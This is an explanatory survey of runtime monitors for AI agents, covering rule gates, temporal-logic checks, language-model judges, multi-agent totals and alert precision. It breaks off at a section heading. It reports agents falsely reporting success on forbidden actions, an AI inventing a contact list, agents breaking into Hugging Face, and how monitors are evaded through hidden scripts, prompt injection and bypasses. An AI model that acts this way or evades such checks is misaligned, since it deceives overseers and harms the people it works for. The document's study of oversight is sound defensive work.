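# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: alerts, escalation and safe modes in multi-agent systems

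## How does a monitor decide that an agent has broken a rule?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as answering emails or paying invoices with little human help. A runtime monitor is software that observes an agent while it works and compares what it does with a policy, the written rules on what the agent may and may not do. The monitor raises an alert when the agent appears to have broken a rule or to be about to break one. If alerts accumulate, the system can escalate, which means moving to a stronger response. It might start by blocking one action and end by putting every agent into safe mode, in which agents keep only the powers judged safe.

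Monitors differ mostly in how much of the agent's activity they examine. Some check only one proposed tool call, the structured request an agent makes to send an email, move money or delete a file. Others also examine the calls that came before it, the agent's written reasoning, or statistics from earlier runs.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that handles a user's email and payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set sum per day to any one recipient, and send nothing once the user has revoked its access. A few lines of code can add up the day's transfers or record a revocation. But deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, and whoever or whatever decides will sometimes get it wrong.

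### Fixed rules on single tool calls

AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, checks each action as the agent proposes it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes each rule as a combination of a trigger, predicates and an enforcement action. For the payment assistant, the trigger might be any call to the transfer tool, the predicate "amount above 1,000 and recipient not on the list", and the enforcement action a block. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) criticise AgentSpec because someone with domain knowledge must write its rules by hand, but their main objection is that the rules detect a violation only when it is imminent or has already happened. Wang helped design both systems.

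*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) is the most careful study that measures what such checks achieve. It uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a booking that the policy says can't be cancelled, receive no error message, and report success. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

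Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates. A gate is a short function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns either "allow" or "reject" with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that fail the conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flown segments. The others cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent has not yet opened. Gates don't call a model, so each check needs only a database read and a comparison.

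Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with 15 fresh seeds per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of it fell on the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once. The stronger GPT-5.2 also went up, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has replicated that result. It may seem odd that blocking an agent helps it finish. The forbidden write would have ruined the task anyway, and the rejection message tells the agent to plan again. (How much of the gain comes from the message and how much from the block, the study cannot separate.)

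The gates differed widely, though. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. In a test with five gates, removing any gate except the cancellation one raised the success rate by three to six points. This was true even of the passenger gate, whose nine blocks were all correct. A gate that makes only correct blocks can still leave the agent stuck. In one task, the agent hit the same gate repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

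A gate also works only for rules that can be checked against the current state, such as one that depends on a fare class, and not for rules that require interpreting an ambiguous promise to a customer. It adds little where tools already reject forbidden requests, as they do in the retail part of the benchmark. There, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop within the noise, which the team traced largely to a coding error that blocked corrected retries.

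### Rules about order and time

A single call carries no history. Take the rule "no payment unless approved within the last 24 hours". In past-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about what has happened so far, it becomes:

G ( pay(x) → O≤24h approved(x) )

G means "at every point of the run", O≤24h means "at least once in the past 24 hours", and x identifies the payment. A small state machine can check the rule. For each payment, it stores one value, a(x), which starts out empty and records the time of the latest approval.

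- When an approval of x completes at time t, set a(x) = t.
- When the agent attempts to pay x at time t, allow the call if a(x) has a value and t − a(x) is at most 24 hours. Otherwise block it.
- Ignore all other events.

Writing the rule out reveals choices that are easy to miss in the English sentence. As written, the rule lets the agent pay the same invoice five times in a day on one approval. If the policy's author wants one approval per payment, the machine must clear a(x) when a payment completes. If it cleared a(x) when the payment was attempted, a payment that failed for technical reasons would use up its approval.

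Ferrando built a monitor of this kind for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may apply a drastic fix only if approval was given within the last six steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three. Because the limits are measured in steps rather than hours, the rule's effect depends on which events reach the monitor. If some diagnostic messages are filtered out, an approval that was too old can fall within the six-step limit. A 24-hour limit would need timestamps. An approval counts only when a trusted validation function has completed, and the monitor ignores the model's own statement that it has approval.

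He also distinguishes attempting an action from carrying it out. If a monitor checks that "no unapproved request has ever occurred", it will report a violation permanently after one blocked attempt. A policy of blocking on every violation then stops all later requests, including valid ones. A gate that checks only whether the current request is permitted can reject one payment and allow the next, while a separate log records the attempt.

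The x in the rule matters because it ties each approval to a particular incident. In one of Ferrando's tests, one piece of software handled approvals and another sent the reports. Six of the eight requests to send a report were unsafe. A monitor that kept a separate history for each incident blocked all six and allowed the two safe ones. When Ferrando erased the incident's identity, an approval for incident A allowed a report about incident B. When he cut off events from the approval software, the monitor blocked both safe reports.

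His main experiment combined the temporal monitor with a second one that inspects a report's destination and text. It ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, while together they let none through and blocked no safe ones. Because a script chose all the actions, the test shows that the monitors' logic and integration work, but not how well they would perform with agents in general. Eight monitors that return immediately add about 0.9 milliseconds at a guarded tool, excluding the time real monitors would need for their own computation.

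*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that type commands into a terminal. There it is often hard to tell from the tool call what will happen, because one line can start a script that does almost anything. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, then runs the upload again. Only the second upload is a violation, although the two upload commands are identical.

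Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the command's system calls (a program's requests to the operating system to read, write or connect) and translates them into abstract actions such as read, copy and upload. Each file is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and a copy inherits the label of its source, even through a chain of intermediate files. The agent's context also has a label, which rises when the agent reads more sensitive data. In simplified form, the upload rule permits an upload only if the source is Public. If every action follows the rules, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

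Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering in copies of production environments). Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Most of the 74 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, which a user might well want to know about. Seventeen involved searches that opened secret files along with everything else. System calls cannot show whether the agent used what it opened, so Tether treats every opened file as used.

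Tether's perfect score is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. It covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action, which excludes database queries and background processes (Tether can block these entirely, with some loss of usefulness). The score also measures fit to known tests, because a language model wrote the 24-rule policy by repeatedly proposing rules and revising them after the team tried them on benchmark traces. A separate trial with an attacking agent is more reassuring, though it had only ten tasks. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, because each bypass led to a specific bug that the team could fix. The tracing tool noticeably slowed the experiments.

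### Which rules can a monitor enforce at all?

The central result dates from 2000, when Fred Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a program run and can stop it enforces only what logicians call safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by some finite point, after which nothing can undo the breach. "No payment without approval" is a safety property, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

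Later work by Jay Ligatti and others enlarged the class by letting monitors hold actions back and release them afterwards. Such a monitor could hold a payment until the confirmation arrived. Ray's theory for tool-using agents rules out this option because a gate has to decide before an irreversible call goes out and cannot recall it. He requires that a gate never let a forbidden run through and never alter a compliant one. His theorem states that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements for a policy that permits at least something if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which beginnings of a run are still permitted.

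One direction of the proof constructs a gate that simulates the recogniser and refuses any action that would take it into a bad state. For the other direction, if the policy were not a safety property, there would be a forbidden run that could still become compliant after any finite number of steps. A gate that leaves compliant runs alone would have to allow every step of that run, and therefore the whole run.

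Adding a deadline makes it possible to detect breaches of some of the excluded rules. "Confirm every payment within 24 hours" has a definite moment of breach, so a state machine with a countdown can flag it. A gate that can only block actions can't prevent that breach except by refusing the payment itself, because the breach is the agent's failure to act.

Memory sets a further limit. A daily cap needs a counter for each recipient, and these counters only go up. Ray shows that an algorithm can still answer basic questions about such policies, including whether a policy is trivial. If a policy has two counters that can also go down, no algorithm can determine in general whether it is trivial. Sistla and colleagues add that a monitor that follows one run cannot enforce properties that compare runs, such as the requirement that secret data have no influence on public output. A monitor that follows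 each agent separately also misses violations that appear only across several agents.

All of this assumes that the monitor gets the facts right. For the rule about personal data, no database holds the answer.

### A language model as the judge

Developers can use a second language model as a judge of whether the agent has broken a rule. The judge receives the policy, the user's request, the agent's trajectory so far (the record of its messages, tool calls and results), the proposed action, and sometimes the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and the monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

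Ray states the trade-off exactly for a single decision. Given the information the judge receives and the share of violations a developer is willing to miss, any rule must wrongly block at least a certain share of harmless actions. Ensembles of judges and wrappers around them can't go below this minimum with the same information. To block fewer harmless actions without missing more violations, the developer has to give the judge more information.

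That is the theoretical argument for including the chain of thought. With more information, the best attainable judge is never worse and may be better. But this applies to the best possible rule, and a real model may handle a long transcript badly. The argument also assumes that the gate does not affect what the judge receives. In practice, a blocked agent proposes something else, and Ray shows that error rates from unmonitored runs need not carry over then. The agent's reasoning also may not be reliable evidence, because a prompt injection (hostile text in a web page or document that steers the agent) can shape what the agent writes. The injection can also influence the judge directly.

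Developers can calibrate a judge by collecting labelled violations and setting the threshold so that the probability of missing a new violation is at most a chosen value. This guarantee holds only on average, and only if future violations resemble the collected ones. Attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. If the judge is weak, meeting the target may require blocking every action.

Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The monitor missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line showed no sign of them. It also sometimes reached different verdicts on the same trajectory in different runs, so a developer who replays an incident may not reproduce the original alert. They varied the judge's rules but did not compare a judge that receives the chain of thought with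 one that doesn't, so their results don't show how much seeing the chain of thought helps.

### Predicting a violation

ProbGuard estimates whether a run is likely to break a rule, so that somebody can act before it does. A rule against collisions, for example, is of little use to a driver if it triggers only once the collision is unavoidable.

The method starts with a handful of yes-or-no facts that people choose for the domain. For a household robot they might be: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each moment of a run then reduces to a short row of answers, its state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often state i led to state j and turns the counts into probabilities:

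P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of steps from i to j, n_i the number of all steps out of i, and k_i the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible but unobserved step from getting probability zero. For driving, Wang and Wei used plain frequencies. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses it to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold θ. In one worked example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chance of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

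Wang and Wei evaluated the method in two simulations. The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and has no language model. Wang and Wei built each chain from 30 recorded runs and tested seven scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs, and its average warning came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation or collision.

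The "up to" matters because the seven averages varied widely: 15.84, 13.41, 12.57, 6.22, 0.77, 0.34 and 0.01 seconds. Three were under a second, and the shortest was less than the tenth of a second that the check itself takes. Stricter settings warn earlier, by as much as 38.66 seconds at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. Even θ = 0.5 gave false alarms on 75% of them. The quiet setting raises fewer false alarms because it waits until a violation is more than 70% likely.

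The household tests used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to work through simulated chores. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of its tasks. With a monitor that halted the agent at a threshold of θ = 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.60% and completed tasks to 10.42%. A warning in the prompt at the same threshold struck a much better balance, with 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% of tasks completed. Halting was safer, but the agent completed too few tasks to be useful.

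With the probabilities worked out in advance, a household check takes less than 50 milliseconds. The accuracy of the chain is a bigger concern than speed. Wang and Wei calculate that certifying their safety estimates to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 recorded driving runs, and that a stronger guarantee in the household domain would take between 530 and about 100,000, but they used 30. More runs would not fix a poor choice of facts to include in the state. If the danger depends on something that happened ten minutes ago and the state leaves it out, the estimate will be wrong.

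### Combining signals and choosing a response

A violation does not have to lead to a block. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a monitor that receives an agent's whole plan before execution, as a list of steps with tools, arguments, permissions and expected side effects. Nine fixed rules and a scan of the arguments (for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious addresses) yield violations, each with a severity. Separately, a small statistical model gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS then goes down a list and takes the first line that applies:

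1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and a risk score of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical violation and a lower score: ask the user to confirm.
4. Any high-severity violation: ask the user to confirm.
5. Any medium-severity violation: send the plan back for revision.
6. No such violation, but a risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user to confirm.
7. Otherwise: allow.

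The rules do most of the detecting, and the score mainly determines how strict the response is. On 128 synthetic test plans, NEXUS detected unsafe plans exactly as well as its rules alone, but it chose the right one of the four responses in 64.1% of cases, compared with 36.7% for the rules. The score moved 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly.

The team wrote the templates behind these plans, so the test was an easy one. (The reported split of 300, 63 and 128 plans adds up to 491, but the benchmark has 428. Either some plans were used twice or a figure is wrong.) On R-Judge, an outside benchmark of recorded agent runs, the gain over plain rules was small enough to be due to chance. On 200 harder plans that Hossain and colleagues wrote without the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS never chose revision, although that was the right response in 40 cases. It allowed 15 of those 40 plans and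 sent the other 25 to the user. Of the 71 plans that it should have blocked, it blocked 30 and allowed six.

As with payments, the monitor needs a record of earlier turns. Without one, NEXUS caught none of 95 harmful steps that the team spread over several turns of a conversation. With a record of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated attempts and cost, it caught all 95 and left 25 harmless conversations alone. The team wrote these conversations for the test too.

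### Deterministic checks or model judges?

Deterministic checks are fast, give the same answer each time, and fail in ways that an engineer can find and repair. Excuses also don't affect their results. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation, but the gate uses only the booking record. The agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

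The argument for model judges is that they can catch violations that leave no mark on the structure of a plan. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, often pairs a harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same tools. When Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS only the tools and not the request, 50.8% of the plans it flagged were harmful. Half the plans in the set were harmful, so its alerts were about as accurate as chance. Code edits raise the same difficulty, because an agent that plants a flaw in a file it has permission to change breaks no rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need a monitor that understands content.

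They also provide the closest thing to a direct contest. The rates for harmless runs count whole runs and not single actions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs stopped | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
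| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether's large apparent lead comes from a comparison that favors it. Its designers tuned the policy on these benchmarks and kept only the runs that Tether can trace, which removes the cases a judge is meant to handle. Even so, on LinuxArena the judge with the written policy stopped about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did, and let through two of 145 attacks. The gap on MonitoringBenchHonest is large enough that tuning probably doesn't explain all of it. The results suggest that deterministic tracking is better at following data through files and scripts, but they are little evidence about anything else.

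In the NEXUS team's own comparison on 200 harder plans, however, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, was better than NEXUS at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real violations) with the share of violations caught, was 0.956 against 0.881. It also chose the right response in 55.5% of cases, against 43.5% for NEXUS. But it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS took 0.2 milliseconds. If an agent already spends seconds on each step, an extra second seems acceptable before a bank transfer, but it would be too long before every file read.

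Determinism also doesn't guarantee that a check is correct. The baggage gate was deterministic and wrong 40 times out of 42. Someone has to turn a policy written in English into a formal rule, and language models do this badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Tether's team guards against such errors by proving that the finished policy satisfies seven stated guarantees, for example that secret data never enters the agent's context. This method catches a policy that violates a guarantee, but not a guarantee that fails to express what its author meant.

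Dantas and colleagues also describe a study whose result contrasts with the gain from the airline gates. On τ-bench, the predecessor of Reddy's benchmark, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. Each finding rests on a single study, so it's hard to know which is typical. The airline gain came almost entirely from one gate that was never wrong, on tasks where the agent could find a way to comply with the rules.

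Most working systems will end up using both fixed rules and a judge, and the judge will be the weak point. For Ray's email policy, a state machine can hold the list of approved recipients without error, but it relies on a judge to determine whether an email contains personal data. If the judge misses one in ten of the emails that do, the whole gate misses them too. Sistla and colleagues propose the same arrangement for harmful code edits, with a classifier supplying facts to Tether's rules, and accept that the guarantees would then hold only to the extent that the classifier is right. Hossain and colleagues suggest first running the checks that need little compute and sending only the doubtful plans to a model, but they have not tested this.

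## What changes when many agents are watched together?

Suppose ten agents pay invoices for one company. Its policy requires a manager's approval for any payment above $10,000 and limits the agents' combined payments to any one supplier to $50,000 a day. In one day, each agent sends the same supplier $9,000. A monitor that checks payments one at a time allows all ten because each is under $10,000, and $90,000 leaves the account.

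To enforce the daily limit, the monitor needs one running total S for each supplier, covering all ten agents. It allows a payment of amount a only if S + a ≤ 50,000, and then adds a to S. The first five payments bring S to 45,000, and the monitor blocks the sixth. The check and the addition have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two agents request 9,000 each while S is 36,000, the monitor can approve both before it updates S. Each payment passes the check, since 36,000 + 9,000 = 45,000, but together they bring the total to 54,000.

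No agent here is the culprit, because which payment comes sixth depends only on scheduling. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, use that term for any run in which every step passes its own check while the run as a whole breaks the policy. Some of their cases have nothing to do with missing totals. An insurer must refer accounts with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. A gate reads $210,000 and lets the account through, a later document adds $75,000, and nothing repeats the check. In another case, three or more exceptions on an account require escalation. The account starts with four, but one step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate and another rules a discrepancy immaterial, so the final gate counts one. Repeating the check before the final commitment would catch the insurer's error, while the exceptions need a recount from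 the original records. (The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.)

Sometimes the monitor lacks a fact that another department holds. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a research agent logs a bug fix in "Titan", a project with a secret name, and a marketing agent announces the Titan fix in an email to customers. Nothing in the marketing department's data marks the name as secret. Wu and Gong prove that no monitor limited to that data can reliably catch the leak. A more capable judge model would not help, because the marketing data could be identical at a second company where the name is public. The monitor would then give the same verdict at both companies and be wrong at one of them.

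*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proves a similar result for lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the lender has less information about one of them. Even if every decision applies the same rule to applicants with the same estimated risk, the groups' approval rates can differ by more than the policy allows.

### Where to put the monitor

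A developer can attach a monitor to each agent, send all events to one central monitor, or combine the two in layers.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Delay | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per agent | That agent's actions and data | The local check only | One agent stops or runs unwatched |
| One central monitor | All agents, including totals and patterns across them | A network round trip on every action, plus any queue | The whole system stops or runs unwatched |
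| Layers | Each agent locally, plus shared totals and labels where a rule needs them | The local check for most actions, a round trip for the rest | Group rules lapse, but local limits still hold |

Most existing monitors either analyse each agent separately or use language models that add delay and cost, according to *LumiMAS* (2025). A central monitor can detect patterns that separate ones miss. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 agents where 18% of cases loop between agents, although the company expects only 2% of cases to need three or more agents. A graph of which agent passes work to which would reveal the loops, and searching such a graph for cycles is a standard technique.

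Centralising can reduce availability and privacy, and it concentrates authority. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) names these drawbacks for software that runs agents' reasoning in one place, and they apply at least as strongly to a monitor that holds every department's data and can stop every agent.

In Wu and Gong's layered design, a small proxy next to each agent intercepts its messages and tool calls. The proxy attaches a signed token to each message, with labels such as "not for external audiences" and a pointer to the source of the data. When the marketing agent tries to send its email, its proxy queries the research department's proxy, which returns only true or false and so shares no confidential data. A check takes 106 milliseconds, including 90 to identify names and other entities in the text.

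On Wu and Gong's 200 constructed scenarios, the system's F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for a prompt-based filter and 0.65 for a rule-based one. But 160 of the scenarios are attacks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89, with a precision of 0.8 and no missed attacks. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the system would work in a company where violations are rare.

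Layers also allow a fallback. If the shared total is unreachable from the start of the day, each local monitor can apply a limit of $5,000 per supplier for that day, which keeps the ten agents within $50,000 but also blocks every $9,000 payment, including legitimate ones. If the total becomes unreachable later in the day, the local limits can divide only what is left. After five payments of $9,000, that is $5,000, or $500 per agent, and each local monitor needs the last total to calculate its limit.

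None of these arrangements covers agents that belong to different companies. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that good tools for watching such interactions don't yet exist, because half of the activity is on someone else's system. Even within one company, there is little evidence about where checks do the most good. *AgentSoV* (2026) treats choosing where to put checks like placing sensors in a factory, with a fixed budget for checks, and notes that no dedicated benchmark exists for this problem.

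### Joining events from several agents

The running total works only if every record identifies the supplier the same way. If the supplier appears under two names and each receives five payments, the monitor keeps two totals of $45,000 and allows all ten. Kurady and colleagues list split identities as a limit of their method and point out that keeping more logs would not solve the problem. Agents need identifiers too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. If several copies share one login, a log can't show which of them acted.

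A monitor that watches many agents together has to put their events in order. If a rule limits total spending, the order affects only which payment gets blocked, but for the rule "no payment without an earlier approval", the order determines whether the rule was broken. A clock that is two seconds fast on one machine can make an approval appear to come after the payment it permitted.

Logical timestamps avoid this problem. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. It raises its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with every message. The recipient keeps the larger value for each entry, then raises its own counter. Event A could have influenced event B only if no entry in A's list is larger than the matching entry in B's and at least one is smaller. If this test fails in both directions, the two events have no definite order. *Causal Past Logic for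 Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) draws on this older work on distributed systems. Logical timestamps miss influence through a shared file, unless the monitor treats writing and reading the file as sending and receiving a message.

The monitor also needs a record of delegation. If each task carries the identifier of the original request and of the agent that passed it on, the monitor can tell ten unrelated invoices from a single $90,000 order that one coordinating agent split into ten. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-proof logs that let an overseer trace a harmful outcome back to its root decision. They also want the duty to identify an owner to extend to agents that other agents create. Without such links, Reid and colleagues write, sub-agents carry on unseen after someone shuts down the agent coordinating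 them.

Labels on data also have to stay attached when agents delegate work. In Wu and Gong's example, two rewrites turn "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" into "Improved login security". A keyword search does not flag the second version, but a token that records where the text came from still carries the restriction. When Wu and Gong removed the tokens from their system, its F1 score fell to 0.53.

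With these links in place, the monitor can group alerts that share an original request, a rule and a supplier. In the payment example, it blocks five payments and raises five alerts about one problem. It can report these alerts as one incident with five entries.

Merging alerts gets harder when the visible symptom is far from its cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a symptom may follow from another agent's earlier error, and that a failed run may contain several errors, where correcting any one of them would have rescued it. Grouping alerts by symptom would then split one cause into several incidents. Grouping too broadly could make two separate attacks on one supplier look like one. It makes sense to keep the original alerts under each merged one so that somebody can separate them again.

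### Why agents on the same model fail together

Alerts from five agents, or agreement among five judges on one alert, may not be five independent pieces of evidence, because copies of a model share its training and therefore its blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. A program checked whether each agent broke a hard rule. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed this check in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one did.

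If two judges each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, both will do so on 0.25%. If their false alarms instead overlapped as much as the agents' failures in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the joint share J would satisfy J / (0.10 − J) = 0.9, which gives about 4.7%, and the second judge would add almost nothing. The overlap for real judges may be quite different, because the experiment measured agents' failures and not monitors' false alarms. An escalation rule that treats overlapping alerts as independent will trigger too easily, and silence from several similar judges is equally weak evidence that all is well.

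Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. This is somewhat at odds with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a base architecture. The same study found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as capability rises. If so, it may become harder to find models that make different errors as models improve.

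Different models can also go wrong together because they read the same bad information, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. A monitor on each agent might have raised dozens of alerts that all traced back to the invented list and the empty file.

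### Finding the decisive error

Once a monitor has combined the agents' events, it can try to find the step at which a run went wrong, preferably before the run ends. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to do this. After every step, the model receives the run so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. It looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

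The team collected about 2,300 runs of multi-agent systems on maths, coding and question-answering tasks. Some failures occurred naturally, and language models voted on where the error lay. The team created others by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue. They trained a model first on pairs of partial runs that differed only by the decisive step, then by rewarding it for naming the right step and agent.

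On held-out runs, the model found the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm on 2.4% of good runs. The best general model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step in 54.0% of failures but raised a false alarm on 43.2% of good runs, so the main gain was in false alarms. That gain may shrink in practice, because real systems produce many runs that include an invalid tool call or a turn that strays from its goal, but in which the agents recover and finish the task. The team excluded such runs from its examples of good ones.

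Results were also weaker on tasks that looked more like office work. The F1 score for identifying the exact step was 77 on maths and 79 on coding, but 49 on question answering and general assistant tasks. On Who&When, an outside benchmark, the model identified the right step in 57.7% of cases and the right agent in 73.1%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

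Other work suggests that early detection is difficult in general. *CatchBench* (2026) uses 660 runs of four agent models on 165 tasks to measure how well a method ranks failed runs above successful ones from only the first part of each. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 0.70 counts as detection. A method that judged each run strictly as it unfolded never reached 0.70, even at the end of the run. A method that compared runs in a batch reached it after the first quarter of each run, but a live monitor may have no finished batch to compare with.

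Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks define the step responsible for a failure differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 that other agents could still repair until step 8, the responsible step is step 8 under this definition and step 3 under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

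The test tasks are also very different from deployed systems. They have reference answers, and their agents take turns, whereas the ten paying agents act at the same time. More importantly, the labels mark failed tasks rather than policy violations. The ten payments all succeed, so there is no failure to trace. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive.

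Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, drops the assumption of a single decisive step and looks for groups of messages that together lead an agent to a forbidden action. Let h(S) measure how strongly the agent's model favours that action when it receives only the messages in S, and let M be all the messages. Each message i gets two scores:

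necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(only i) − h(no messages)

Suppose two messages both claim that the agent may switch off audit logging, and either is enough by itself to cause the violation. Deleting only one changes little, so each has low necessity, but deleting both prevents the violation. The method therefore searches for small groups of messages to delete and reruns the agent's decision without them.

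Across 1,670 constructed conversations, deleting the selected messages cut violations from 93% to 6%, while deleting only the most necessary message cut them only to 45%. In a simulated software deployment where agents wrote their own messages, violations fell from 98% to 9%, and correct decisions about whether to deploy rose from 20% to 79%. Repeated, interchangeable messages accounted for 61% of these violations. A merged alert that names one message as the cause would often mislead.

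The method only works if someone specifies the forbidden action in advance, and it disrupts good decisions too. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, deleting the selected information cut correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%. Chidichimo's simulated deployment is closer to real operations than a maths problem, but the constructed conversations had only 10 to 50 messages, and the deletions worked less well in the longer ones. By comparison, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

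## How many alerts are false, and what happens when there are too many?

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that together take 240,000 actions a day, and that one action in 100,000 breaks a rule. That makes 2.4 violations a day. The company's monitor catches 90% of violations and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one permitted action in a thousand. On a typical day, the monitor raises about 2 true alerts and 240 false ones.

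Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of alerts that are real violations. If p is the share of actions that are violations, d the share of violations that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.001, precision is 0.0089, or just under 1%. Two of the 242 daily alerts are actual violations. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 40 hours a day, or five people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

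### Why rare violations make most alerts false

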